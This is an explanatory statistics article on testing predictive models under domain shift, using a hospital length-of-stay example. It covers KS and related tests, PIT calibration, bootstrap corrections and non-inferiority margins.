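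The KS test is weak in the tails. Both CDFs must approach 0 at one end and 1 at the other, so the gap between them there is always small, as *A Higher-Order Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test* (Sadhanala, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains. Random variation in the gap is also smaller in the tails, but the test applies the same critical value everywhere. With 500 cases per domain, the critical value at the 5% level is about 0.086, which is 2.7 standard errors at the median and nearly 14 at the 99th percentile.

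### Which errors to compare

The KS test can also reject when performance has not got worse. If hospital B's exponential errors average half of hospital A's, the KS distance is 0.25, and a test with 500 cases per hospital will almost certainly reject. The ward described earlier, where a model is off by two days for everyone in hospital A but by zero or four days in hospital B, gives a distance of 0.5 with no change in the mean absolute error. A rejection shows only that the distributions differ. (If the analyst compared patients' ages instead of errors, it would show only that the patients differ.)

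The result also depends on whether the analyst compares signed or absolute errors. Suppose the signed errors $y - f(x)$ are normal with a standard deviation of 1 day, and a mean of +0.5 days in hospital A and −0.5 days in hospital B. On average, the model predicts stays that are too short in A and too long in B. The KS distance between the signed errors is 0.38, but the absolute errors have exactly the same distribution. A bed manager would care about the signed errors, because predictions that are consistently too short leave the ward without enough beds.

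Two domains with the same distribution of signed errors also have the same distribution of absolute errors, but a test on absolute errors can detect some changes with fewer cases. If the errors are normal with a mean of zero and their standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.2, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.044 for signed errors and 0.088 for absolute errors. The distance is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. With signed errors, the gaps in the two tails are equal in size but opposite in sign, so the distance reflects only one of them. Taking absolute values combines the tails and doubles the gap. The true distance reaches the critical value at about 1,900 cases per domain with signed errors and at fewer than 500 with absolute errors.

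The KS statistic is the same for absolute and squared errors, because squaring preserves the order of non-negative numbers and the statistic doesn't change under any increasing transformation of the data (*Some notes on biasedness and unbiasedness of two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test*, 2011). The R function that Hassani, Silva and Marvian Mashhad describe in *KSPA* offers a choice of absolute, squared or fourth-power errors, but all three give the same KS statistic. A loss that penalises predictions more for being too short than for being too long would order the errors differently, so it could give a different result.

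### Testing for "worse"

To claim that errors are larger in the target domain, the analyst needs a one-sided statistic:

$$D^+ = \max_x \{\hat F_S(x) - \hat F_T(x)\}.$$

The one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is large when the share of errors above some value $x$ is much greater in the target domain than in the source. With $n$ cases from one domain and $m$ from the other, its large-sample 5% critical value is $1.224\sqrt{1/n + 1/m}$, or 0.077 with 500 cases per domain.

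Even a one-sided rejection does not show that the model is worse overall. In the ward example, hospital B has more patients with errors above three days but also more with errors below one day, so with enough patients the one-sided tests in both directions would reject. The model is unambiguously worse only if $F_T(x) \leq F_S(x)$ at every $x$. Target errors are then stochastically larger than source errors, and the average of any loss that increases with error size is at least as high in the target domain. A one-sided KS rejection establishes the inequality only at some $x$, so the analyst should also plot both CDFs and test the average loss.

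Hassani and Silva (2015), in *A Kolmogorov-Smirnov Based Test for Comparing the Predictive Accuracy*, use the KS test to compare two sets of forecasts. A two-sided test checks whether the error distributions differ. A one-sided test then checks whether the forecasts with the lower average error also have stochastically smaller errors. The standard KS test assumes that the two samples are independent, but two models forecasting the same series will probably both make large errors in a week that is hard to predict. Comparing one model's errors on different patients in two hospitals avoids this problem, although the patients within each hospital must still be independent.

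Sample sizes often differ because the source domain usually has more data. *Some notes on biasedness and unbiasedness of two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* proves that the two-sided test is biased at some significance levels when the sizes differ, meaning it rejects certain false null hypotheses less often than a true one.

### Other ways to compare the distributions

Several other statistics test whether two distributions are equal, but they weight the differences in other ways. In the table, $\hat H$ is the empirical CDF of the pooled errors, and the sums run over all the pooled errors. *Power Studies For Two-sample Methods For Multivariate Data* (2025) gives the formulas for the first three statistics.

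| Statistic | What it measures | When to prefer it to KS |
|---|---|---|
| Cramér–von Mises | $\sum (\hat F_S - \hat F_T)^2$, the squared gap over the whole range | Modest gaps in the same direction over much of the range |
| Anderson–Darling | $\sum (\hat F_S - \hat F_T)^2 / [\hat H(1 - \hat H)]$, the same with extra weight in the tails | Differences among the smallest or largest errors |
| Kuiper | The largest gap in one direction plus the largest in the other | A change in the spread of signed errors |
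| Maximum mean discrepancy | The largest difference in the mean of any function in a chosen class | Errors with several components |
| Wasserstein distance | The area between the two CDFs | Changes where the size of the errors matters |

The 20% rise in exponential errors suits the Cramér–von Mises test because the gap has the same sign at every $x$. *Robust Multivariate Nonparametric Tests via Projection-Averaging* (2018) proves that, as samples grow, the smallest Cramér–von Mises distance that a permutation test based on that distance can detect shrinks as fast as it can for any test. This result concerns the worst case, so another test may still do better against a particular kind of change.

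The Anderson–Darling test gives a gap at the 99th percentile about 25 times the weight of an equal gap at the median. In the example where 1% of errors are enormous, the true Anderson–Darling distance reaches the test's 5% critical value at about 10,000 cases per domain, compared with 37,000 for KS. That is still a lot of data, because Anderson–Darling, like KS, uses only the order of the errors, not their size.

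An analyst can also give the tails more weight in the KS statistic by dividing the gap by $[\hat H(1-\hat H)]^\nu$. Dimitrova and colleagues cite work by Finner and Gontscharuk on normal samples with different means and variances, in which the test was most powerful when $\nu$ was between 0.3 and 0.6. They also cite studies in which the Kuiper test was at least as powerful as KS, Cramér–von Mises and Anderson–Darling at detecting a change in the scale of a normal distribution.

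Sadhanala and colleagues extend the KS test to account for the size of the errors. The ordinary test compares the share of errors above each threshold $t$. Their first-order version compares the average amount by which errors exceed $t$, counting errors below it as zero, and higher orders use powers of the excess. For absolute errors with $t = 0$, the first-order comparison is the difference in mean error, so a few enormous errors can affect the test. In a simulation with 250 cases per sample and normal distributions with variances of 1 and 1.44, power increased up to the second order and then stopped improving, because extra weight on the tails also adds noise that eventually cancels the benefit.

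The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) depends on a kernel $k$, a function that measures how similar two cases are. Its square is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar k_{SS} + \bar k_{TT} - 2\bar k_{ST},$$

where $\bar k_{SS}$ is the average similarity of two independent source cases, $\bar k_{TT}$ that of two independent target cases, and $\bar k_{ST}$ that of a source case and a target case. It is large when cases resemble others from their own domain more than those from the other domain. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, whose bandwidth determines how close two cases must be to count as similar. MMD is useful when a model predicts several outcomes at once, because KS handles only one number per case. Lan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum-of-Differences Test for Comparing Multivariate K-Sample Distributions*, note that classical tests such as KS may perform poorly on multivariate data, and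 propose a test that can also compare more than two samples at a time. But a Gaussian kernel has an upper limit, so MMD with this kernel is no better suited than KS to finding the 1% of cases with enormous errors.

The Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the difference in means. The distance is about 10 in the example with errors 1,000 times the source average. Its null distribution depends on the shape of the errors, so Maillard and Saumard calibrate the test by permutation. Their guarantee of power applies to errors with a bounded range.

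No test is the most powerful against every difference. Sadhanala and colleagues cite Janssen's result that any nonparametric test has useful power against only a limited set of alternatives, and more power against some differences generally means less against others. Before looking at the data, the hospital should therefore decide which change in the errors would do harm and choose a statistic suited to detecting it.

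## How can a predicted distribution be tested in a new domain?

Distributional regression predicts the whole distribution of an outcome given the inputs. For example, a model might predict that a patient's hospital stay follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 6 days, which implies a 39% chance that she leaves within 3 days and a 10% chance that she stays longer than 14. A bed manager could not work out these probabilities from the predicted mean alone. For another patient, the model might predict a mean of 2 days or a distribution with a different shape.

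The null hypothesis in this section is that the predicted distribution is correct for every input in the target domain, $\hat F(y \mid x) = P_T(Y \leq y \mid x)$.

### Engression

*Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) proposes a distributional regression method that can sometimes extrapolate beyond the range of the training inputs. A neural network takes the inputs $x$ and random noise $\varepsilon$ and returns one possible outcome, $g(x, \varepsilon)$. Running it many times for the same $x$ with fresh noise gives a sample from the predicted distribution.

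Training minimises the energy loss, which is based on a measure of distributional fit called the energy score:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,|Y - g(X,\varepsilon)| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,|g(X,\varepsilon) - g(X,\varepsilon')|\,\Big],$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ are independent draws of the noise. The first term alone would make every draw equal to the median outcome, and the second rewards spread. Suppose that half of the patients with certain inputs leave at once and half stay for 10 days. Predicting 5 days for all of them gives a loss of 5. Drawing 0 or 10 days with equal probability also gives a first term of 5, but the second term reduces the loss to 2.5. The true distribution always has the lowest expected loss.

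Whether engression can extrapolate depends on where the noise is added. Shen and Meinshausen add it to the input, $Y = g(X + \eta)$, whereas most regression models add it to the output, $Y = g(X) + \eta$. Suppose the input is a severity score that goes no higher than 10 in the training data, and the noise shifts it by up to 2 points either way. Some patients with a recorded score of 10 will have the outcome $g(12)$, so the training data contain information about $g$ beyond 10. If the noise were added to the output, their outcomes would contain information only about $g(10)$.

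Shen and Meinshausen prove that, with unlimited training data, engression recovers $g$ up to $x_{\max} + \eta_{\max}$, the largest training input plus the largest noise. They assume that the noise is symmetric and is added to the input before $g$ is applied, and that $g$ is smooth, non-linear and strictly monotone, at least near the edge of the training range.

The guarantee for the predicted distribution is weaker. When $g$ is increasing, the predicted $\alpha$-quantile is correct only up to $x_{\max} + \eta_{\max} - Q_\alpha(\eta)$, where $Q_\alpha(\eta)$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the noise. In the example, the predicted median is correct up to a score of 12. If the noise is uniform between −2 and 2, the 95th percentile is correct only up to 10.2. A test of the whole distribution could therefore correctly reject the prediction for patients with a score of 11, even if every assumption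 held.

If the noise actually enters after the function, engression can produce a nearly straight line. Shen and Meinshausen prove this for a quadratic model trained at only two input values. If the true curve is $x + x^2$ and the training inputs are 1 and 2, the fit approaches $4x - 2$, which gives 14 at $x = 4$ instead of the true 20. They regard this as a useful fallback because least squares has no unique solution in that setting.

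They also tried the method on 590 combinations of real variables and data splits, with every test case outside the training range. After tuning, engression's squared error exceeded the best method's by more than 10% in 28% of combinations, compared with 54% for linear regression and 56% for a neural network trained on squared error. Squared error measures only the accuracy of the predicted mean, so these results don't show whether the predicted distributions were correct. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues test engression, among other methods, on simulated domains.

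### The probability integral transform

Each patient has a different predicted distribution but only one outcome. The probability integral transform (PIT) puts these outcomes on a common scale by evaluating each predicted CDF at the observed outcome:

$$U_i = \hat F(Y_i \mid X_i).$$

A patient who stays for 3 days has a PIT value of 0.39 if the predicted mean was 6 days, and 0.78 if it was 2 days.

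If the predicted distribution is correct and continuous, then for any $u$ between 0 and 1,

$$P(U \leq u \mid X = x) = P\big(Y \leq \hat F^{-1}(u \mid x) \mid X = x\big) = u.$$

PIT values are therefore uniform for every input, and so also when pooled across patients. Hospital B can compute them for its labelled cases and apply the one-sample KS test with $F_0(u) = u$. A rejection is evidence that the predicted distribution is wrong for at least some of its patients. The hospital could instead check how often outcomes fall inside the predicted 50% interval, the 90% interval and so on, but this produces many correlated tests. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) points out that a single test of uniformity avoids having to correct for them.

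Suppose the model predicts exponentially distributed stays and every patient's true mean stay is 20% longer than predicted. The KS distance is 0.067, the same as when the average error rose by 20%. The true distance now reaches the 5% critical value at about 410 cases. The test needs no source data because it compares the target sample with a known distribution. To test whether anything changed between the hospitals, the analyst can run a two-sample KS test on the PIT values from both, using held-out cases from hospital A.

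A histogram of the PIT values helps diagnose the error. If the predicted distributions are too narrow, the values concentrate near 0 and 1. If they are too wide, the values cluster in the middle. If patients stay longer than predicted, there are too many values near 1.

Hospitals often record stays in whole days, so the predicted CDF has jumps and the ordinary PIT values are not uniform. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) describes a randomised version that solves this problem. If the model gives a 30% chance of a stay of at most 2 days and a 45% chance of at most 3, a patient who stays for 3 days gets a random PIT value between 0.30 and 0.45.

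Engression has a similar problem because it produces samples instead of a formula for the CDF. The analyst can draw $m$ outcomes from the model, count the number $r$ below the observed one, and use $(r + \tau)/(m+1)$, where $\tau$ is a uniform random number between 0 and 1. If the model is correct, this quantity is exactly uniform, by the same ranking argument that justifies adding 1 in the bootstrap p-value.

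### When the model has been fitted to the test cases

The ordinary KS critical values are valid if hospital A fixed the predictor using other data and hospital B's patients are independent, because the PIT values are then independent uniform draws under the null hypothesis. Fitting the model to the cases being tested invalidates the critical values, and *Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test* (2025) lists this as a common misuse of the test.

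If hospital B re-estimates the mean and standard deviation of a normal prediction from the same patients it uses for the test, the fitted distribution will be closer to the sample than the true one is. For example, if those patients happen to have unusually long stays, the fitted mean will also be too high. This is called the Lilliefors problem, after the statistician who computed corrected critical values by simulation in 1967. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives an example with 15,494 observations, where the correct 5% critical value is 0.0074, compared with 0.0109 in the ordinary table. Using the ordinary table would reduce the type I error to less than 1%, and the test would miss many real faults.

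The correct critical value depends on the model and the parameters fitted, so the analyst usually has to estimate it with a parametric bootstrap:

1. Fit the parameters $\hat\theta$ to the target cases and compute the KS distance $D$ between their PIT values and the uniform distribution.
2. Keep the inputs and simulate a new outcome for each case from the fitted distribution.
3. Fit the parameters again to the simulated cases.
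4. Compute the distance $D^*$ using the new parameters.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 $B$ times. The p-value is $(1 + \#\{D^* \geq D\})/(B+1)$.

Step 3 is essential. *On approximating the distributions of goodness-of-fit test statistics* (2008) compares this procedure with one that keeps the original estimates throughout. The second procedure only reproduces the ordinary critical values, because it compares every simulated sample with the distribution that generated it.

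The correction can be large. *Crossing the Kolmogorov-Smirnov Boundary* (2025) fits a lognormal distribution to the volumes of a sample of trees and finds a KS distance of 0.101. The ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.913, and the bootstrap with refitting gives 0.590.

Refitting in the bootstrap also changes the null hypothesis, from the ordinary test's hypothesis that one finished set of predictions is correct to the hypothesis that some choice of parameters would make the model correct in the target domain. A hospital could reject the score it bought but find no evidence against a recalibrated version.

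The bootstrap's guarantee holds in large samples and requires the parameter estimates to vary smoothly with the data. *Computationally efficient goodness-of-fit tests through kernelized Stein discrepancy* (2025) states a condition of this kind for its own test. The condition is hard to verify for a neural network, and refitting the network hundreds of times takes a lot of computation. Hospital B can avoid both problems by recalibrating the model on some of its patients and testing it on the others with the ordinary critical values.

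### Errors that cancel

A model can have uniform PIT values even if its predictions are wrong for individual inputs. For example, a model that ignores the inputs and predicts the hospital's overall distribution of stays for every patient has perfectly uniform PIT values in that hospital, so the test would reject it no more often than chance, however much data from there is used.

Errors in opposite directions can also hide each other. Suppose the true outcomes are normal with a variance of 1, and the model predicts the right variance but a mean that is 0.5 too high for half of the patients and 0.5 too low for the rest. Write $z$ for $\Phi^{-1}(u)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal CDF. Within the half whose predictions are too high, the gap between the CDF of the PIT values and the uniform CDF is

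$$\Phi(z + 0.5) - \Phi(z),$$

which is largest at $z = -0.25$, where it equals 0.197. The largest gap in the other half has the same size and the opposite sign. When the analyst pools the two halves, the gap becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Phi(z+0.5) + \Phi(z-0.5)\big] - \Phi(z),$$

and its largest absolute value is only 0.029. The true distance reaches the 5% critical value at about 47 cases within either half, but at about 2,200 cases in the pooled sample.

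Folding the PIT values around their midpoint, with $V = |2U - 1|$, is like taking absolute errors. It doubles the pooled distance to 0.058, which reduces the number of cases needed to about 550, but it also cuts the distance within either half from 0.197 to 0.058.

Errors that cancel in one hospital may not cancel in another. If the patients whose predictions are too high make up 80% of the target domain instead of 50%, the pooled distance rises from 0.029 to 0.124, and about 120 cases are enough for it to reach the critical value. This happens even though the model and the distribution of the outcome given the inputs stay the same. Hou and Xia (2026), in *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift*, similarly note that a regression function can be close to the truth on average over the source inputs but far from it over the target inputs.

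Uniform randomised PIT values imply more when the outcome is yes-or-no, such as death. They are then equivalent to auto-calibration, according to *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021), which means that outcomes match the forecasts among cases that receive the same forecast. For example, 20% of the patients given a 20% risk die, but that group could still include a mix of patients whose true risks are 10% and 30%.

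### Testing the distribution given the inputs

A predicted distribution is correct at $x$ if and only if the PIT values of patients with those inputs are uniform. *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps* (2026) therefore models how the distribution of PIT values varies with $x$. For example, if 20% of frail patients have PIT values above 0.9, twice as many as expected stay beyond their predicted 90th percentile. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* describes a simpler approach, which is to divide cases into bins by predicted uncertainty and test each bin. This would not help in the example above, because every prediction has the same variance.

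Andrews (1997), in *A Conditional Kolmogorov Test*, avoids choosing bins by checking many overlapping groups at once. His statistic is

$$CK_n = \sqrt{n}\,\max_{j}\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\mathbf{1}\{Y_i \leq Y_j\} - \hat F(Y_j \mid X_i)\big]\,\mathbf{1}\{X_i \leq X_j\}\right|,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise, and $X_i \leq X_j$ means that patient $i$'s value is no larger than patient $j$'s on every input. For each patient $j$, the sum takes everyone with inputs no larger than $j$'s, and compares the number whose outcomes are at most $Y_j$ with the number the model predicts.

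The null distribution depends on the inputs and fitted parameters, so Andrews uses a parametric bootstrap. This keeps every patient's inputs, simulates outcomes from the fitted model, refits the parameters and recomputes the statistic. If hospital A fixed the predictor in advance, hospital B can skip the refitting. The null hypothesis then completely specifies how to simulate the outcomes, so the p-value, with the usual 1 added to its numerator and denominator, is valid for any sample size.

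Suppose that in the earlier example the predictions are too high for patients below the median age and too low for the others. A test of this kind, applied to PIT values with age as the only input, takes the share of all patients who are younger than $x$ and have a PIT value of at most $u$, and compares it with its expected value. The largest gap, at the median age, is half of 0.197, or 0.099. In large samples the 5% critical value is at most $1.48/\sqrt{n}$, so about 225 cases are enough for the true gap to reach it, compared with 2,200 for the pooled KS test.

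Rothe and Wied (2013), in *Misspecification Testing in a Class of Conditional Distributional Models*, extend the idea to models whose parameters are themselves functions, such as quantile regression fitted at every level. They compare the observed joint distribution of inputs and outcomes with the one the model implies:

$$T_n = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\mathbf{1}\{Y_i \leq Y_j\} - \hat F(Y_j \mid X_i)\big]\,\mathbf{1}\{X_i \leq X_j\}\right)^2.$$

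The quantity in brackets is the same as in Andrews's test, but Rothe and Wied add up its squares, as in the Cramér–von Mises test, instead of taking the maximum. Their bootstrap draws new inputs with replacement from the observed ones, simulates an outcome for each from the fitted model, then refits the model and recomputes $T_n$.

### Many inputs

Both tests lose power as the number of inputs grows, because fewer patients have values no larger than a given patient's on every input. With ten independent inputs, on average only one patient in 1,024 does, or about two in a sample of 2,000. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues address this general problem by testing the overall distribution of predicted outcomes instead of the distribution for each set of inputs. Their approach has more power to detect many faults, but it can miss errors that cancel out across sets of inputs.

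Hu, Li and Xia (2026), in *Model Checking for Regressions Based on Weighted Residual Processes*, study a related failure in tests of the predicted mean. A classical statistic, the integrated conditional moment, is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j,k}\hat e_j\,\hat e_k\,\exp\big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\|X_j - X_k\|^2\big),$$

where $\hat e_j$ is the difference between patient $j$'s outcome and the fitted mean. It is large when patients with similar inputs have errors in the same direction. With many inputs, hardly any two patients are similar. For $p$ independent standard normal inputs, the average weight on a pair of different patients is $3^{-p/2}$, which is 0.33 for two inputs and 0.004 for ten. The statistic is then little more than the average squared error, which contains no information about patterns in the errors. The usual wild bootstrap multiplies each error by a random number, often 1 or −1, and converges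 to the same constant, so it cannot supply a useful critical value.

In Hu and colleagues' simulations with 100 cases, this test at the 5% level rejected a correct model 5.2% of the time with two inputs and 0.1% with ten. It rejected one incorrect model 44% of the time with two inputs and 1.4% with ten.

Their alternative test reduces the inputs to a single number, $g(X)$, and checks whether the errors are related to it. To simulate the null hypothesis, they resample the errors, add a little random noise, attach them to the fitted means and refit the model. With 100 cases and ten inputs, the test detected the same incorrect model 92% of the time when the analyst used the correct form of the alternative hypothesis to construct $g$, and 32% of the time with a more general construction. The type I error rates were 6.4% and 6.0%, respectively.

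The new test's stated null hypothesis holds for a predicted distribution with the right mean, even if the spread is wrong. The test could still reject such a distribution if the spread varies with the inputs, because the method assumes that errors are independent of the inputs. The theory also requires $p^3 \log n / n$ to be small, where $p$ is the number of parameters. Hu and colleagues apply the test to a linear model that predicts the latitude of a piece of music's origin from 68 audio features. Using 1,059 pieces, they report a p-value of approximately zero. The theory gives this p-value little support because $p^3 \log n / n$ is about 2,000 here, but their residual plots also suggest that the linear model is inadequate.

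A test can also keep some power by examining only a few inputs at a time. *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?* (2026) checks a model of a yes-or-no outcome over every pair of inputs and takes the largest discrepancy score. With ten inputs there are 45 pairs. Its parametric bootstrap keeps the inputs fixed, simulates each outcome from the predicted probability and recomputes the maximum in every round, which accounts for the search over pairs.

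An analyst can also choose the relevant inputs in advance. For example, *Orthogonal Integrated Conditional Moment Tests for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (Lu and Song, 2026) tests whether the effect of smoking in pregnancy on birth weight varies with the mother's age. The test adjusts for many characteristics, but only age enters the indicator in its KS statistic. A hospital worried about its older patients could use Andrews's test in the same way, with predictions based on every input and groups defined by age alone. This test would have more power against errors that vary with age, but it could miss errors that cancel among patients of the same age.

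## How can a test show that a model is good enough?

The null hypothesis of a non-inferiority test is that the model is worse in the target domain by at least a margin $\delta$. The model passes only if there is enough evidence to reject that hypothesis, whereas it passes a test of equal risk unless there is enough evidence of a difference.

Medical researchers have often claimed equivalence without testing for it. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 studies published between 1992 and 1996 that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 59 of them (67%), researchers based the claim on a non-significant test for a difference. Only 23% used an appropriate test with a margin set in advance.

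### The non-inferiority test

Let $d = R_T(f) - R_S(f)$ be the true rise in risk from the source domain to the target domain. With zero–one loss, this is the drop in accuracy. The hypotheses are

$$H_0: d \geq \delta \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: d < \delta.$$

If $\hat d$ is the observed drop and SE its standard error, the test statistic and one-sided p-value are

$$z = \frac{\hat d - \delta}{\text{SE}}, \qquad p = \Phi(z),$$

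where $\Phi$ is the standard normal CDF. The only change from an ordinary test is that the analyst subtracts the margin first. For skewed losses, the studentised bootstrap also works. The analyst subtracts $\delta$ from the observed difference before dividing by the standard error, and counts the resampled statistics at or below the result.

Suppose a risk score is right for 90% of patients in hospital A and 88% in hospital B, and hospital B has set a margin of 3 percentage points. With 1,000 patients from each hospital, the standard error is

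$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{1000} + \frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{1000}} = 0.0140,$$

or 1.40 points. For the test of equality, $z = 2/1.40 = 1.43$ and the two-sided p-value is about 0.15. For the non-inferiority test, $z = (2-3)/1.40 = -0.7$ and the p-value is about 0.24. The hospital has not shown that accuracy fell, and it has not shown that the fall is acceptable either.

With 10,000 patients from each hospital and the same accuracies, the standard error is 0.44 points. The test of equality gives $z = 4.5$, and the non-inferiority test gives $z = -2.26$, with a p-value of about 0.012. Both tests reject their null hypotheses, so the score is less accurate in hospital B, but by less than 3 points.

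A study can therefore show that accuracy differs between two hospitals, that the difference is acceptable, both or neither. Suppose there are 5,000 patients per hospital and accuracy in hospital A is 90%. If accuracy in hospital B is 89.5%, the study can show that any loss is acceptable, but not that accuracy fell at all. At 87.5%, it can show that accuracy fell but can't rule out a loss larger than the margin. At 84%, it can show that the loss exceeds the margin, which is a much stronger finding than being unable to rule that out.

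The number of patients needed depends heavily on the true drop in accuracy. If true accuracy is 90% in both hospitals, about 1,240 patients from each give the non-inferiority test 80% power at the 5% level. If it falls by 2 points, the same power requires about 12,100 from each, because the test must distinguish a drop of 2 points from a drop of 3.

### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test rules out large differences in both directions, so it suits questions such as whether two versions of a model are interchangeable. A hospital that would welcome higher accuracy needs only the non-inferiority test.

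The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, or TOST. The null hypothesis is $|d| \geq \delta$, which the analyst splits into $d \leq -\delta$ and $d \geq \delta$. The test statistics are

$$T_- = \frac{\hat d + \delta}{\text{SE}}, \qquad T_+ = \frac{\hat d - \delta}{\text{SE}},$$

and the p-value is the larger of $1 - \Phi(T_-)$ and $\Phi(T_+)$. The analyst declares equivalence only if both tests reject. With small samples, a $t$ distribution replaces the normal one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends Welch's version, which doesn't assume equal variances, whenever the two samples differ in size.

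The procedure needs no correction for running two tests. If the domains differ by at least $\delta$, at least one of the two null hypotheses is true, and the analyst must reject it to falsely claim that the difference is smaller than $\delta$. At the 5% level, the analyst makes this error at most 5% of the time. The error rate is highest when the true difference is exactly $\delta$ and falls as the difference grows.

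TOST gives the same decision as a confidence interval. The upper test rejects when $T_+ < -z_{1-\alpha}$, which rearranges to $\hat d + z_{1-\alpha}\,\text{SE} < \delta$. The lower test rejects when $\hat d - z_{1-\alpha}\,\text{SE} > -\delta$. Together, these conditions mean that the interval

$$\hat d \pm z_{1-\alpha}\,\text{SE}$$

lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. At the 5% level, $z_{1-\alpha} = 1.645$ and this is a 90% interval, because each test allows a 5% error on one side. In the example, the 90% interval for the drop runs from −0.3 to 4.3 points with 1,000 patients per hospital, and from 1.3 to 2.7 with 10,000. Only the second lies inside the margin. For non-inferiority, only the upper end matters.

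Some researchers use a stricter test. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of machine-learning decision models, tests non-inferiority at a one-sided level of 0.025, which requires the upper end of the 95% interval to lie below the margin. With 10,000 patients per hospital, the upper end is 2.9 points, so the score would still pass.

Small studies may be unable to show equivalence. At accuracies near 90% and with fewer than about 540 patients per hospital, a 90% interval is wider than the 6-point window between −3 and 3, so it cannot fit inside. Lakens's sample-size table implies that 80% power requires 1,713 patients per hospital, even if the true accuracies are equal.

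### Mistakes that help a model pass

Underestimating the standard error leads to false alarms in a test of equality and false reassurance in a non-inferiority test. Suppose hospital B is a group of 100 hospitals with 100 patients each, and the intra-hospital correlation of the losses is 0.05. The 10,000 target patients then have an effective sample size of about 1,680. The standard error rises from 0.44 to 0.85 points, the non-inferiority p-value rises from 0.012 to 0.12, and the score no longer passes. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes a non-inferiority test for comparing two models on clustered data.

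Poor data can also help a model pass the test. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, warns that badly delivered treatments can hide a real difference, which favours the conclusion that investigators in such trials usually hope for. Wrong labels have a similar effect on accuracy. If staff at both hospitals record 10% of outcomes wrongly at random, every difference in accuracy shrinks by a fifth, so a true drop of 3.5 points looks like 2.8. Collecting data from more patients would then make the hospital more likely to accept a score it should reject.

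### A margin relative to what?

The usual reference point is the model's own performance in the source domain. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) uses this reference point in a test for target domains without labels. A hospital could instead set an absolute limit on errors, or compare the score with the best model it could obtain for its own patients. The table applies several requirements to the same score, which is 88% accurate in hospital B. The last row assumes that hospital B has trained its own model, which is 92% accurate on the same patients, and that one model is right and the other is wrong for 8% of them.

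| Requirement in hospital B | 1,000 patients per hospital | 10,000 patients per hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 points below hospital A | Not shown (p = 0.24) | Shown (p = 0.012) |
| Less than 2 points below hospital A | Not shown (p = 0.50) | Not shown (p = 0.50) |
| More than 85% accurate | Shown (p < 0.01) | Shown (p < 0.001) |
| Less than 3 points below the local model | Not shown (p = 0.87) | Not shown (p > 0.99) |

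A margin relative to the source is convenient because the developer has usually measured source accuracy already. But a score can fail the test just because the new patients are harder to predict, and one that was poor to begin with can pass. A margin in percentage points also allows a larger relative increase in errors when a model is very accurate. A drop from 90% to 87% raises the number of errors by 30%, while a drop from 98% to 95% raises it by 150%. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* also considers tests of the relative change in risk, which avoid this problem.

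An absolute limit makes sense when the hospital can tolerate only so many mistakes, however well the model performs elsewhere. Testing against it requires no source data, so the standard error is smaller, and 1,000 patients are enough in the example. But meeting the limit may mean little. If 86% of hospital B's patients survive, a rule that predicts survival for everybody would also be more than 85% accurate.

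If the hospital could replace the score, the most relevant comparison is with the best attainable model. Nobody knows how accurate that model would be, only that it would be at least as accurate as the local model. In the example with 10,000 patients, the 90% interval for how far the score falls short of the local model runs from 3.5 to 4.5 points, so the score must also be more than 3 points worse than the best attainable model. If the score had come within 3 points of the local model, it might still have been more than 3 points worse than the best attainable one.

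### Who should set the margin, and when?

Choosing the margin is mostly a judgement about harm. The European Medicines Agency's guideline on margins for drug trials requires a justification on both clinical and statistical grounds and says that no rule covers every situation. Consultation on the agency's draft replacement, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), closed in May 2026. Axelsson describes estimates of the smallest important difference based on input from patients, clinicians or expert panels. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* cautions that this difference varies widely between patients and clinicians, and may be smaller than the trial designer's margin. A developer who sells a score shouldn't choose the margin alone, because the developer gains from a wide margin while patients are harmed by the extra errors.

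According to Axelsson, a widespread guideline in drug trials is that the margin should be at most half of the standard treatment's advantage over a placebo, using the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for that advantage. For the score, the equivalent of a placebo is whatever the hospital would do without it. If the score's advantage over simple clinical rules could be as small as 4 points, a margin of 3 would let it lose most of that advantage and still pass. Under the guideline, the margin could be at most 2 points, and the score in the example would fail.

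Lakens suggests that psychologists with no practical or theoretical basis for a margin use the smallest effect their sample has enough power to detect. This would be a poor way to approve a risk score, because a hospital could accept a very large loss simply by having little data. With 100 patients per domain, it has 80% power to show non-inferiority only for a margin of about 10.6 points. Lakens acknowledges that the data are uninformative about many plausible effects when the bounds are this wide. Knopov and Shvai reject this method and define the margin as the smallest difference that would change the practical decision.

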